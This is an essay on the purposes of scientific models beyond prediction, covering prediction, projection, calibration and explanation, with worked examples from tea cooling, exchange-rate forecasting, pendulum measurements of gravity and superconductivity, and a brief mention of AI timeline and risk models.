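# Purposes of modeling beyond prediction, and which of them AI timeline and risk models serve

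## What a scientific model is and what counts as prediction

A scientific model is a simplified representation of something, which people build and manipulate to learn about the thing itself. It can consist of equations, computer code, a physical object or a description in words. Meteorologists run computer models of the atmosphere, engineers tow model ships through tanks of water, and economists reason about markets in which every buyer knows everything. Forecasting is the use most people think of first. Scientists also use models to explain, to find out what is possible and to decide what to measure. *Why Model?* (Epstein 2008), a lecture to researchers who simulate societies on computers, lists sixteen reasons for modeling other than prediction.

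### Model, target and idealization

Someone pours tea at 90 °C in a kitchen at 20 °C and wants to know when she can drink it. The tea starts 70 degrees warmer than the room. A simple model of its cooling supposes that this gap shrinks by 5 percent every minute, so that the temperature after t minutes is

T = 20 + 70 × 0.95ᵗ

The formula gives 62 °C after ten minutes and 45 °C after twenty. She likes her tea at 55 °C, which it reaches after thirteen and a half minutes, when half the gap has closed.

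A model's target is the part of the world it represents, which here is this cup in this kitchen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, by Roman Frigg and Stephan Hartmann, divides learning from a model into two steps. Scientists first learn about the model by building and manipulating it, then translate what they have learned into knowledge about the target. The second step can fail even when the first is done flawlessly. Engineers who tow a 1:100 model of a ship can measure the water's resistance, but the real ship does not meet a hundred times that resistance. The relation between the two is complicated, and the engineers have to work it out separately. Some models have no target, such as physicists' models of the ether, a substance they thought carried light but that does not exist.

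An idealization is an assumption that the modeler makes on purpose, knowing it is false of the target. The tea formula contains several. It assumes that the tea is equally hot throughout, that the kitchen stays at exactly 20 °C however much heat the cup gives off, and that the rate stays at 5 percent, although steam carries heat away fastest while the tea is hottest. The formula also leaves out the color of the cup, but this is an omission rather than an idealization, because the formula assumes nothing false about the color. The encyclopedia's example of an idealization is a model of motion on an ice rink that assumes no friction, although real ice has a little.

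A model that assumes frictionless ice can help us understand real ice. One explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Laymon, treats the frictionless case as a limit. If a skater's motion comes steadily closer to the frictionless case as the ice gets smoother, then conclusions about the frictionless case hold approximately for a real rink. This condition fails in some systems, where the behavior at the limit is unlike the behavior anywhere near it. Some philosophers also hold that certain idealizations cannot be removed from a model without dismantling the whole model. A false assumption can therefore be treated as an approximation of a true one in only some models.

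### Parameters, calibration and sensitivity analysis

A parameter is a quantity that the modeler sets before running the model. The tea formula's three parameters are the starting temperature, the room temperature and the 5 percent. She can read both temperatures off a thermometer. The 5 percent depends on the cup, the amount of tea and the draft from the window, and no instrument in her kitchen measures it directly.

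She can get at it by calibration, which means adjusting a parameter until the model's output matches observations. At minute ten she puts a thermometer in the tea and reads 62 °C. The gap has shrunk from 70 degrees to 42, and a loss of 5 percent a minute is the rate that produces this. (Forecasters use the same word for something else. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time.)

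Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs and watching how far the output moves. Suppose she is unsure of the room temperature by two degrees either way. The tea is ready after 13.0 minutes at 18 °C and after 14.1 at 22 °C, a difference of about a minute. Now suppose the cooling rate could be anything from 4 to 6 percent. The tea is ready after 17.0 minutes at 4 percent and after 11.2 at 6 percent, a spread about five times as wide. If she has time for only one more measurement, she should measure the cooling rate. This ranking depends on the ranges she tried. If the kitchen might be at 5 °C or at 35 °C, the room temperature would matter much more.

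Epidemiologists work the same way. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a new disease with two uncertain quantities: the number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune (2.2 or 3.0) and the time between one case and the cases it causes (3 days or 4.5). Modelers run all four combinations to see which uncertainty affects the size of the outbreak more. The exercise includes no policy decision, but it can direct research toward the more influential quantity.

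### Prediction

Prediction in the strict sense means anticipating well-defined facts reliably and with useful accuracy before the modeler knows them.

At minute ten, our tea drinker uses the formula to predict that her tea will be 45 °C at minute twenty, but the thermometer then reads 47 °C. This kind of error is expected, because she calibrated the formula while the tea was hottest and steam was speeding up the cooling. Two degrees make no difference to when she drinks the tea, so the prediction succeeded for her, but the same error would be a failure for a chemist who has to hold a reaction within half a degree. Judging a prediction therefore requires knowing what it is for. Showing that the formula is reliable takes several cups and a statement of the conditions under which it works, such as an open cup away from the window.

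A prediction can be about the past. If her flatmate logged the temperature of yesterday's cup of tea and she has not seen the log, she can predict the readings. A forecast is a prediction about the future. A prediction can also give a limit instead of a single number, such as "The tea will not fall below 20 °C", which is easy to check.

Scientific papers often use "predict" in a much weaker sense, in which a model predicts whatever it outputs. In this sense, the formula predicts 45 °C as soon as she types it into a calculator, whether or not anyone has made tea. Every model predicts in this sense, including bad ones, so we can't judge a model's worth by whether it does.

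Matching data already in hand also falls short of prediction. The formula agrees with the reading at minute ten because she chose the 5 percent to make it agree. More parameters make the problem worse. A curve with six adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through any six readings, yet it may give a boiling or freezing temperature for the tea an hour later. Modelers often try to guard against this by setting aside part of the data and testing the finished model on it, but this works only once. If she dislikes the result, adjusts the formula and tests it again on the same readings, she has calibrated on those readings too, and a good match no longer shows that she can predict anything. A similar problem arises across a field when only the models that passed get published. A model with an excellent fit may still predict well, but the fit alone doesn't show whether it does.

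Even careful writers use "prediction" in more than one sense. Epstein argues that plate tectonics explains earthquakes but does not let anyone predict when and where one will occur. Thompson and Derr (2009) disagree in *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict*. Troitzsch (2009), in *Not All Explanations Predict Satisfactorily, and Not All Good Predictions Explain*, observes that the two sides are using one word for answers to different questions. The first question is what kinds of behavior a type of system can show at all. For example, hot drinks in cooler rooms cool quickly at first and then slowly. The second is what kind of behavior a particular system will show soon, such as whether this cup will go on cooling for the next ten minutes. The third is what state that system will reach, such as 45 °C at minute twenty, give or take a couple of degrees. Troitzsch holds that every good explanation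 answers the first question, but many cannot answer the third. He thinks Epstein meant prediction in the third sense, while Thompson and Derr accepted statements as weak as "earthquakes occur" as predictions.

Under the strict definition of prediction, plate tectonics does not predict that earthquakes occur, however well it explains them, because people knew about earthquakes long before the theory existed. A claim that earthquakes will be more frequent in a region where nobody has yet kept records would be a prediction.

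### Projection

The tea drinker might carry her cup out to a balcony where the air is at 5 °C. If the rate stays at 5 percent, the formula puts the tea at 56 °C after ten minutes on the balcony, against 62 °C in the kitchen. Both figures are projections, which are results the model gives if certain assumptions hold, and she makes no claim about which assumptions will. Climate scientists also use the term. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses the research, has to describe a century of warming without knowing how much carbon dioxide people will emit. The IPCC's *Annex VII Glossary* distinguishes projections from predictions because projections depend on assumptions, for example about future economies and technologies, "that may or may not be realized".

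Runge and colleagues grant that every forecast rests on assumptions too, but say forecasts and projections differ in how the modeler treats her doubt about those assumptions. A forecaster includes that doubt in a single statement of what is likely to happen. Someone making projections picks out a few assumptions, holds each fixed in turn and usually gives them no probability. Projections can be turned into a forecast if the scenarios cover everything that might happen and somebody gives each a probability. If there is one chance in four that our tea drinker goes outside, her forecast is 62 °C with probability three quarters and 56 °C with probability one quarter. A projection can also be turned into a prediction through carelessness, since according to a World Bank climate glossary, it becomes one once somebody brands it "most likely".

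A projection can miss because its assumptions didn't come true or because the model was wrong about what follows from them. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, tried to separate these two sources of error. The hub, a collaboration of modeling teams and public health agencies, published fourteen rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022, with four scenarios in each. In seven of the rounds, a new variant upset the assumptions, on average 22 weeks into the projection period. The evaluators therefore excluded the weeks after an unforeseen variant had taken over, and for the remaining weeks kept only the scenarios closest to what had happened. In the 31 percent of the material that was left, the ranges meant to contain the true number of cases 95 percent of the time did so 79 percent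 of the time when the teams' models were combined, and about 40 percent of the time for a typical single model. So the models were overconfident even where the assumptions roughly held, and the single models were badly overconfident. Comparing all the projections with outcomes would have hidden how much of the error came from the models.

The method matters because a modeler who calls her figures a "projection" can always say, if they turn out wrong, that the conditions they assumed did not hold. That answer is legitimate if she stated the conditions in advance, precisely enough for others to check. Otherwise, no outcome could show that her projection was wrong.

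### Implicit and explicit models

Most people simply leave a cup of tea for a quarter of an hour before drinking it, but this habit also rests on a model. It assumes a certain sort of cup and room, though whoever has the habit has probably never put either assumption into words. Epstein argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic, a war or a migration will unfold is likewise using an implicit model. Its assumptions are hidden, nobody has checked whether they are consistent or what follows from them, and nobody knows how they relate to the data. When critics ask Epstein whether he can validate his model, he replies, "Can you validate yours?" On this view, people can choose only whether to write their model down.

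Forrester (1971) had already argued in *Counterintuitive behavior of social systems* that people run households, firms and governments on mental images, which are themselves models, so their only choice is which model to use. Sterman (2002), in *All Models Are Wrong*, added that people need formal models to test their mental ones, because research finds that they have a very poor understanding of feedback, time delays and effects out of proportion to their causes.

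Writing a model down lets other people rerun it, change an assumption they reject and see what difference the change makes. Epstein says he does not see how anyone could do a sensitivity analysis on a model in the head, and the tea example supports his point. If the drinker switches to a thin steel mug and her usual quarter-hour wait no longer works, habit alone does not show her what went wrong. With the formula, she can see that the 5 percent is the number to measure again.

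The argument doesn't show that a written model will be more accurate than an unwritten one. A habit formed over a thousand cups already accounts for steam and drafts, and it may well beat a formula that ignores both. Likewise, an expert's hunch about an epidemic could be better than a page of equations. Writing a model down makes it easier to criticize, but someone still has to criticize it. For policy, Epstein claims only that models can discipline the discussion and make unavoidable judgments "more considered". That benefit can be tested for, and it might turn out to be absent.

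If a model does not forecast, or forecasts badly, what else can it be good for, and how could anyone tell? The second question is harder, because anyone can defend a failed forecast by saying that the model was never meant to predict. That defense is sound for some models, but it is weak until somebody names the job the model was meant to do and says what failing at it would look like. These questions are pressing for artificial intelligence because researchers have built models that estimate when AI able to transform the world economy will arrive and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Neither event has a precedent, so nobody can check these models against a record of similar cases, and the people who rely on them have to act before the outcome is known.

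## The view that a model should be judged by its predictions

Many scientists would say that every model, whatever its purpose, should be judged by whether it correctly predicts facts that nobody used in building it. The best-known statement of this view is in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), where the economist Milton Friedman held that the only relevant test of a hypothesis's validity is comparing its predictions with experience. Economists have argued about the essay ever since. According to a later book about it with the same title, people disagree over whether following Friedman made economics succeed or fail as a science.

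### Friedman on false assumptions

Friedman begins with policy, where anyone who recommends a law is predicting what will happen with it and without it. He argues that both sides of the minimum wage dispute want workers to earn a living wage. They disagree about whether a legal minimum will reduce poverty by raising pay or increase it by putting people out of work. A model that doesn't predict which will happen doesn't help a legislator, however much insight it offers.

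Friedman, too, allows predictions about the past, as long as the person making them doesn't yet know what happened. He adds that the predicted facts must belong to the class of phenomena the hypothesis is meant to explain.

The controversial part of the essay is about assumptions. Economists commonly assume that firms know their costs and the demand for their products, and maximize their expected returns. Critics objected that no real business works this way. Friedman replied that this was no defect. He argued that a hypothesis is important if it explains a lot with a little, and that it can do so only by ignoring most of what is going on, so its assumptions will always be false as descriptions.

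Friedman's main example is the formula for falling bodies, s = ½gt², where s is the distance in feet, t the time in seconds and g about 32. It predicts that a ball dropped from a 64-foot roof will land after two seconds, and a compact ball comes very close to that. The formula is exact only in a vacuum, while air pressure at ground level is about 15 pounds per square inch. Friedman thinks we can only tell whether 15 is close enough to zero by testing the formula on falling objects. It works for the ball on the roof but fails badly for a feather. It also fails for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, although the air is thinner there and the assumption of a vacuum is nearer the truth. The formula predicts that this ball will fall the first 10,000 feet in 25 seconds and then be moving at 800 feet a second, but a real ball reaches a top speed and stops accelerating. Someone who judged the formula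 only by how close the air was to a vacuum would wrongly expect it to work better for the ball dropped from 30,000 feet than for the one dropped from the roof.

Friedman applies the same reasoning to the leaves on a tree, which are positioned as if each one had worked out where it would get the most sunlight and moved there. An expert billiard player shoots as if he had solved the equations of motion. Firms behave as if they maximized their returns, partly because those that fall too far short go out of business. Friedman does not claim that leaves, players or firms actually do these calculations.

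The leaves example also shows where the argument is weakest. The hypothesis treats leaves as if they could move at once to the best-lit position. If they could, a potted plant turned with its bushy side to the wall would soon be bushy on the window side again. In fact the plant has to grow new leaves first. Friedman could answer that this failed prediction, like the one about the feather, marks a limit of the hypothesis. But a gardener who knows that leaves multiply where light falls could have identified that limit before anyone turned the pot. Friedman allows that assumptions can provide indirect evidence about a hypothesis but denies that they can determine where it will hold, which the gardener's knowledge seems to do.

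### Explanation as prediction after the fact

Friedman's essay treats explaining and predicting as nearly the same activity. The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim had given a reason for this in 1948, arguing that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and conditions that held beforehand. For example, the laws of motion and last week's positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon imply that the Earth's shadow will cross the Moon tonight. An astronomer who presents this deduction today predicts the eclipse, and if she presents the same deduction tomorrow, she explains it. So an explanation that could not have served as a prediction must be missing a law or a condition. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis.

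The thesis also holds that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation, but this claim is weaker. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses with surprising precision from a model we now think is wrong. Troitzsch recounts that by 1965 Hempel had accepted this difficulty and become cautious about the claim, but still defended the converse, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. If the converse is right, anyone who says "my model explains but does not predict" has an incomplete explanation.

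### Why unknown facts make a better test

A theory that implies a fact does so whether its author learned the fact before or after devising the theory, so it isn't obvious why a successful prediction should count for more than a good fit to known facts. According to *State of the field*, a survey of this debate, philosophers have struggled to justify even the mild view that known facts count as evidence but count less than predicted ones. The history of science hasn't settled the question either. The wave theory of light correctly implied that a bright spot should appear in the middle of a round object's shadow, but scholars still disagree about whether physicists at the time gave the theory special credit for this.

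The most practical reason to judge a model by its predictions is that this test leaves the modeler the least room for self-deception. If she knows the result she has to reach, she can tune the model toward it, as the tea drinker could, perhaps without noticing, but she can't tune it toward a fact she doesn't have. Other claims for a model leave her more latitude, because she largely decides when it has "illuminated" something. This argument requires neither the symmetry thesis nor Friedman's indifference to assumptions, and it applies even to a modeler who has no interest in forecasting.

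### Exchange-rate models on later data

Economists had a chance to see the difference after March 1973, when the major currencies began to float. Within a few years they had several theories of what moves exchange rates, and the equations fitted the data reasonably well. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, asked how well the same equations did on months that had played no part in fitting them. They took three leading models, all of them special cases of one equation:

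s = a₀ + a₁(m − m\*) + a₂(y − y\*) + a₃(r − r\*) + a₄(π − π\*) + a₅TB + a₆TB\* + u

In this equation, s is the logarithm of the dollar price of a foreign currency, m and y are the logarithms of the American money supply and real income, r is the short-term interest rate, π is expected long-run inflation, and TB is the accumulated trade balance. Stars mark the foreign country's figures, and u is the part the other terms don't explain. The Frenkel-Bilson model sets the last three coefficients, a₄ to a₆, to zero. The Dornbusch-Frankel model, in which prices adjust slowly, includes expected inflation, and the Hooper-Morton model includes both expected inflation and the trade balances.

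Meese and Rogoff fitted each model to the data up to November 1976 and used it to forecast the exchange rate one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They then added December's data, refitted the models and made new forecasts, repeating this each month until June 1981. They compared the results mainly with those of a random walk, which uses no economics, has no parameters to fit, and predicts that the exchange rate at any future date will be the same as today's.

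Meese and Rogoff also gave the economic models a large advantage. To forecast next March's exchange rate from the equation, a forecaster needs next March's money supplies, incomes and interest rates. Meese and Rogoff supplied the true figures to rule out the defense that the models explain exchange rates well and forecast badly only because their inputs are hard to forecast. The evaluators of the COVID-19 hub had a similar reason for keeping only the scenarios closest to what happened.

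Even so, none of the models had a smaller typical error than the random walk in the main comparison. The table gives the errors at twelve months, roughly in percent, from a version of the test that used price levels in place of money supplies, because the demand for money had become unstable. (The measure is the root mean square error, which weights large misses heavily.)

| Exchange rate | Random walk | Frenkel-Bilson | Dornbusch-Frankel | Hooper-Morton |
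|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Dollar/yen | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Dollar/pound | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Dollar against ten currencies | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

That version of the test also covered forecasts one and six months ahead, which makes 36 comparisons between an economic model and the random walk. The random walk had the smaller error in 35 and tied in the other. According to at least one retelling, 37 of 40 published models failed on new data, but the paper contains no such count, and its authors fitted the models themselves.

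Some variants did beat the random walk. At twelve months, the Dornbusch-Frankel model's error for the yen/mark rate was 16.0 percent, against 19.4 percent for the random walk. But a variant that worked for one currency or horizon usually failed for another. The random walk also forecast poorly, with an 18 percent error for the yen. Rogoff (2008), in his *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"*, stressed that he and Meese had shown only that the random walk did no worse than the models, not that it did better.

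The case is strong evidence that a good fit can mislead a whole field. It also shows that a failed prediction can reveal that a model is wrong without revealing why. In a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, also from 1983, Meese and Rogoff took the coefficients from theory and earlier research instead of estimating them. The models still failed at horizons up to a year, so poor estimates were not the main problem. They then examined the assumptions one by one, including the standard account of how much money people want to hold, but could not identify which one was responsible. An economist can use Friedman's rule to decide when to reject a model, but to repair it she has to ask which of its assumptions are false in a way that matters.

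The models did better in later tests, though not by much at first. In *Was it Real?*, a follow-up that ran to 1984, Meese and Rogoff found that the models did "somewhat less badly" in the most recent years. Rogoff judged in 2008 that the original result still held for horizons between a month and a year. The models had done better beyond two years, and they had also correctly predicted that a currency tends to rise when surprise news from a central bank raises expected interest rates. Ince, Molodtsova and Papell list papers, several of them their own, in which models built on the Taylor rule, a formula for how central banks set interest rates, beat the random walk on new data.

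Rogoff discusses a more interesting defense by Charles Engel and Kenneth West. Today's exchange rate already reflects what traders expect of future money supplies and interest rates, so it can behave almost like a random walk even if the economic theory is true. A failure to forecast it is then no evidence against the theory. Rogoff accepts that this might explain the poor forecasts, but it does not explain why the models fit badly even when given the true inputs. The defense shows that modelers should check what a theory implies about predictability before counting a missed forecast against it.

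### Explanation without prediction

In 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued against the symmetry thesis with an example from medicine. Paresis is a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and most of them never get it. A doctor can explain a patient's paresis by his syphilis, but she could not have predicted it a year earlier. Even if she had known about the syphilis, she should have expected him not to develop paresis.

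In Troitzsch's account, Hempel replied that in such cases the doctor often knows too little to explain the outcome either. He conceded that sometimes we can learn only from the event itself that the necessary conditions were in place, but he considered this a practical obstacle, not a logical one. Each man is partly right, because syphilis explains why this patient has paresis and his uninfected neighbor does not, but not why he has it and another infected patient does not. The explanation the doctor does have also implies that nobody without syphilis will develop paresis, a prediction that a single case could refute.

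Epstein revived the dispute for computer modelers. Besides plate tectonics, he cited lightning, which electrostatics explains although nobody can predict where the next bolt will strike, and evolution, which explains the origin of species but doesn't predict next year's flu strain. Thompson and Derr answered that each theory explains exactly as much as it predicts. Plate tectonics explains and predicts roughly where earthquakes happen, but it can't predict or explain why an earthquake of a given strength hits a given place on a given day. They added that geologists would be overjoyed to make such predictions, mainly because they would then have a better theory.

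Thompson and Derr also tried to show that Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which Epstein's readers would think of as purely explanatory, makes predictions. In the model, simulated residents move house if too few of their neighbors are of their own kind. Residents who want only a few such neighbors still end up in segregated districts, because the isolated ones keep leaving. Residents who want to live only among their own kind stay mixed, because nearly everyone is unhappy and keeps moving at random. From this they derive the odd prediction that, in real cities, integrated neighborhoods should be full of intolerant people trying to get out, and segregated ones should contain tolerant people who are embarrassed to live there. This is definite enough to check, but Thompson and Derr had not checked it and say only that they suspect research would bear it out.

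Troitzsch's distinction between senses of "predict", described in the previous section, resolves part of this disagreement. He also divides the most demanding sense, predicting a system's future state, into predictions with a margin of error, such as a weather forecaster's expected temperature, and exact predictions, such as an astronomer's time for an eclipse. He argues that geologists would need to know the shape, speed, temperature and viscosity of rock many kilometers down to forecast earthquakes with narrower margins, and even then they could not predict the exact day. A similar limit applies to stock markets. A programmer can both predict and explain a crash in a simulated market because she can see every simulated trader's beliefs. Nobody can load the beliefs of all real traders into the program, so for a real market she can at best say what kind of behavior to expect.

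### How much of the dispute remains

If predictions can be about patterns, distributions or what happens under stated conditions, most of the examples no longer divide the two sides. Epstein himself accepts statistical predictions, such as how often large epidemics occur relative to small ones. One of his reasons for modeling is to guide data collection, and his example is that physicists deduced the existence of radio waves from Maxwell's equations before anyone had looked for them, which is clearly a prediction. Models can still fail under this broader definition, as the exchange-rate models did when Meese and Rogoff tested a conditional claim.

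Even in this wider sense, a prediction has to concern facts that are new to the modeler. Epstein describes a simulation that reconstructs the history of the Anasazi, an ancient people of the American Southwest, and considers it explanatory without insisting that it predicts. On Friedman's terms, the simulation would predict if it implied something about a settlement that archaeologists had not yet excavated, but not if it only reproduced the population history they already had.

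Part of the remaining disagreement comes from confusing a model's purpose with its test. Epstein was listing reasons to build models. Thompson and Derr accuse him of saying that nobody should evaluate a model by its predictions, which is a stronger claim than most of his lecture supports. A biologist can build a model only to understand a disease, and her colleagues can still reasonably ask what new fact it implies, to find out whether she has understood the disease.

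There is also disagreement about explanations that imply nothing new. *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), a paper in the philosophy of science, argues that scientists should be suspicious of any explanation that cannot generate predictions, because predictions are a check on the imagination. Epstein's remark about the Anasazi suggests he would be more lenient. It seems right to be suspicious when deciding how much to believe such an explanation. But suspicion doesn't refute it, and a scientist may have good reason to keep an untested explanation while she looks for a way to test it.

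Friedman admitted that people must sometimes judge a hypothesis before anyone can test it properly, and he thought they would then rely on whether similar assumptions had worked elsewhere. His example is the hypothesis that employers discriminate less in competitive industries than in monopolies. An economist is likely to find it plausible, because the assumption that employers pursue money has worked for her on other questions. A sociologist, whose successful theories rest on other assumptions, is likely to doubt it. Neither is unreasonable, and they may go on disagreeing until someone tests the hypothesis.

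## Models as mediators between theory and the world

Friedman's test compares a finished model's predictions with the facts. In *Models as mediating instruments* (1999), philosopher of physics Margaret Morrison and historian of economics Mary Morgan looked instead at how scientists build and use models. They argued that models are instruments, partly independent of both theory and data, and that scientists can use them to investigate either one. They called such models mediators.

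They were arguing against a view, held by many philosophers at the time, that a scientific theory is simply a family of models, meaning the mathematical structures in which its laws hold. On that view a model belongs to its theory, and the only remaining question is how well it matches the world.

### Construction, function, representation and learning

The account has four parts, and the first is about how models are built. In a chapter of the same book, Marcel Boumans found that economists had made their business-cycle models out of theory, data, mathematical techniques, analogies and views about policy. He compared building a model to baking a cake without a recipe.

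Morrison's example is a model of fluid flow. Around 1900 physicists had equations for a fluid with friction but could not solve them for water flowing past a solid body. They could solve the equations for a fluid without friction, but these implied that the water exerts no drag on the body, which is false. Ludwig Prandtl watched water run past obstacles in a small tank and concluded that friction matters only in a thin layer next to the surface. He built a model with friction inside that layer and none outside it, and could then calculate the drag. Prandtl took the equations from theory and the idea of dividing the flow in two from watching the tank.

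The second part concerns function. Scientists use models to work out what a theory implies, apply it to cases it doesn't obviously cover, design equipment and take measurements. In each case the model is an instrument, and like most instruments it is separate from what it is used on.

The third part of the account, representation, explains why we can learn from models and thermometers but can't learn about nails by studying a hammer, which is also separate from the nail. The height of the column in a thermometer represents the temperature of the tea, while nothing about a hammer represents the nail. Morrison and Morgan think models resemble thermometers in this respect, because they represent some aspect of the world, of a theory, or of both. They allow a model to represent its target partially and in another medium, as a column of mercury represents heat, without mirroring it. In her chapter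 of the book, *Models as autonomous agents*, Morrison asks how models can inform us about the world when they rest on descriptions we know to be false, such as that of an electron as a point with no size.

The fourth part is learning, which Morrison and Morgan say comes much more from building and manipulating a model than from looking at it. Morgan's example is a mechanical balance that the economist Irving Fisher drew in 1911 to represent the equation MV = PT, where M is the amount of money, V the speed at which people spend it, P the price level and T the volume of trade. A purse of money hangs on one arm and goods hang on the other. The purse's distance from the pivot stands for V, and the goods' distance stands for P. Someone looking at the drawing sees an equality she already knew. If she imagines adding coins to the purse, she finds that she could restore the balance by hanging the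 goods farther out, adding more goods or moving the purse inward. She may also notice that a real balance swings before it settles, and wonder whether prices overshoot in the same way. That is a good question she would not have thought of from the equation, but she would need data on prices, not the balance, to answer it.

### Why partial independence matters

The four parts support one argument:

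1. Scientists build a model from theory and data together with other things, such as analogies and simplifications.
2. Neither the theory nor the data therefore settles in advance how the model will behave, so working with it can turn up something new.
3. The model still contains some of the theory and some of the data, so what turns up has a bearing on both.
4. Scientists can therefore use the model to learn about the theory, about the world, or about how the two fit together.

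Morrison and Morgan compare the relation between a model and a theory to the correlation between two quantities. Someone who knows one quantity learns nothing new by looking at the other if the two are perfectly correlated, and can infer nothing about the other if they are uncorrelated. Similarly, a model that merely restated a theory could not add to it, and a model with no connection to the theory could not be used to learn about it.

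The comparison is helpful but has limits. People buy a good thermometer because its readings correlate almost perfectly with temperature, so the comparison doesn't imply that a model improves as it becomes more independent of theory or data. The argument shows only that a model must be partly independent for people to learn anything new from it. It doesn't show that what they learn is true, and the most serious objection to the account starts from this point.

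### The pendulum corrected to measure gravity

The pendulum shows how a false model can become an accurate instrument. For a small weight on a light string, the time T of one full swing, there and back, is

T = 2π√(l/g)

where l is the length of the string and g the acceleration due to gravity. Anyone who measures l and T can therefore calculate g. But the formula holds only for tiny swings. Gravity pulls the weight back in proportion to the sine of the angle θ, and the derivation replaces the sine with the angle itself. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Physical Pendulum* works out the first correction for wider swings, with θ now the starting angle in radians:

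T ≈ 2π√(l/g) × (1 + θ²/16)

Suppose a student in Washington releases a one-meter pendulum from 10 degrees and times the swing at 2.0108 seconds. The uncorrected formula gives g = 9.764 meters per second squared. Dividing the time by a correction factor of 1.0019 gives 2.0070 seconds, the time for a very small swing, and g comes out at 9.801. Without the correction, a better stopwatch would give her more decimal places but would not remove the error. Morrison and Morgan distinguish the precision of a measurement, which depends on the quality of the apparatus, from its accuracy, which depends on the corrections the experimenter has added to the model.

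Professionals make many more of the corrections on the list. In *The Value of Gravity at Washington*, Heyl and Cook (1936) swung tubes of fused silica in a vacuum case for the National Bureau of Standards and measured gravity as 9.8008 m/s². They let the tubes swing no more than about half a degree, where the correction for amplitude is about 5 parts in a million of the period. Air had a much larger effect. Their lightest pendulum took up to 1.0050 seconds to swing one way at normal pressure and 1.0029 in a near-vacuum, so air alone caused about as large an error as the student's 10-degree swing. They thought this effect was best handled by experiment, and they timed the pendulum at four pressures to estimate the effect of the air that remained in the case.

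Another correction had gone unnoticed for most of the method's history. A pendulum bends slightly as it swings, which lengthens the period. C. S. Peirce pointed this out on theoretical grounds in 1884, but he calculated an effect so large that it seemed incredible. Ten years later the German geodesist Helmert confirmed that the effect was real, though smaller. He put the error at 18 parts in a million for one pendulum that scientists had already used to measure gravity in France. The correction for Heyl and Cook's stiffer tubes was between 2 and 7 parts in a million.

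Heyl and Cook's worst problem was the knife-edge on which the pendulum rocked. The pressure there could reach several tons per square centimeter, and the edge wore down or gave way in places too small to see under a microscope. They had no formula for this. They tried agate, silica and several metals, reground the edges and got their best results from a particular chrome steel. They also found that the amplitude formula did not fully account for the effect of wider swings, and they blamed the knife-edge for the rest.

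The case fits the account well. Newton's laws supplied the original formula and some of the corrections, but Heyl and Cook could not have learned from theory alone how a worn edge affects the pendulum, and they could not have used their raw timings without the formula. The approach also works outside a national laboratory. *Pendulum*, an article in the *American Journal of Physics*, describes a simple laboratory experiment that yields g to four significant figures once the experimenter makes the corrections.

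### The London brothers' model of superconductivity

With the pendulum, physicists knew the right theory from the start. The second case is harder because they did not. A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance when it is cold enough. Until 1933 physicists pictured it as an ordinary metal with the resistance set to zero. Electromagnetic theory then implies that a magnetic field can't change deep inside the metal. If B is the strength of a field running parallel to the surface and x is the depth, the equation is

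d²(∂B/∂t)/dx² = (1/λ²) ∂B/∂t

where λ is a very small length. This means that any change in the field dies away within a thin layer below the surface. A metal cooled first and then placed in a field should keep the field out, while a metal cooled inside a field should trap it. In 1933 Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld cooled metals inside a field and found that the metals pushed it out.

Two years later the brothers Fritz and Heinz London proposed a different equation:

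d²B/dx² = B/λ²

Now the field itself, and not just any change in it, decays with depth. The field at depth x is B = B₀e^(−x/λ), where B₀ is the field at the surface, so 37 percent of the field is left at a depth of λ and less than 1 percent at 5λ.

Differentiating the new equation with respect to time gives the old one. The reverse doesn't work, because integrating the old equation leaves an unknown constant, which is the field that was in the metal when it was cooled. The theory of the day allowed this constant to have any value. The Londons in effect set it to zero, because Meissner and Ochsenfeld had found no trapped field.

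Physicists learned about both the world and their theories from the model. It implied that a magnetic field should reach a short way into a superconductor, and by the end of the 1930s experimenters had found that it does. It also implied that a deeper theory should start by explaining why the field is expelled, not why resistance is zero. The Londons suggested that the electrons might act together like those of one enormous atom, in a state that a magnetic field hardly disturbs. In 1957, John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published a theory that gave roughly this kind of explanation.

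### How independent was the London model?

Nancy Cartwright, Towfic Shomar and Mauricio Suárez made the case famous among philosophers in 1995. *Stabilization of phenomenon and meaning* (Potters 2019) recounts their claim that the phenomenon had driven the Londons' work, and that the brothers had developed the model independently of theory "in method and aims". The three philosophers thought most philosophical accounts of models could not accommodate this, because those accounts assumed that scientists build models starting from a theory.

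Steven French and James Ladyman replied in *Superconductivity and structures* (1997) that the model owed much more to theory than this. The Londons kept all of electromagnetic theory and took the comparison with a giant atom from quantum mechanics. French and Ladyman also defended the view that theories are families of models, arguing that it can accommodate the Londons' model if a model is allowed to share only part of its structure with a theory. With Otávio Bueno, they returned to the dispute in two 2012 papers, *Models and structures* and *Empirical factors and structure transference*.

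French and Ladyman have a strong case against independence in method and aims, since it is hard to describe how the Londons worked without mentioning theory. But Morrison and Morgan claimed only partial independence, and the constant of integration is enough to establish that, because its value was determined by an experiment and not by theory.

This defense, however, makes nearly every model partly independent, because a single choice that theory left open is enough. Even the tea drinker's formula qualifies, since she got her 5 percent from a thermometer. A model's partial independence is therefore no reason to trust it.

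Potters thinks the dispute has gone on so long because both sides wrongly treat superconductivity as a settled phenomenon for which the Londons found a representation. In his view, physicists were still working out what superconductivity was while they worked out what the new equations meant. The Meissner result makes this plausible, since before 1933 "superconductor" meant a metal without resistance and afterward it meant a material that also expels magnetic fields.

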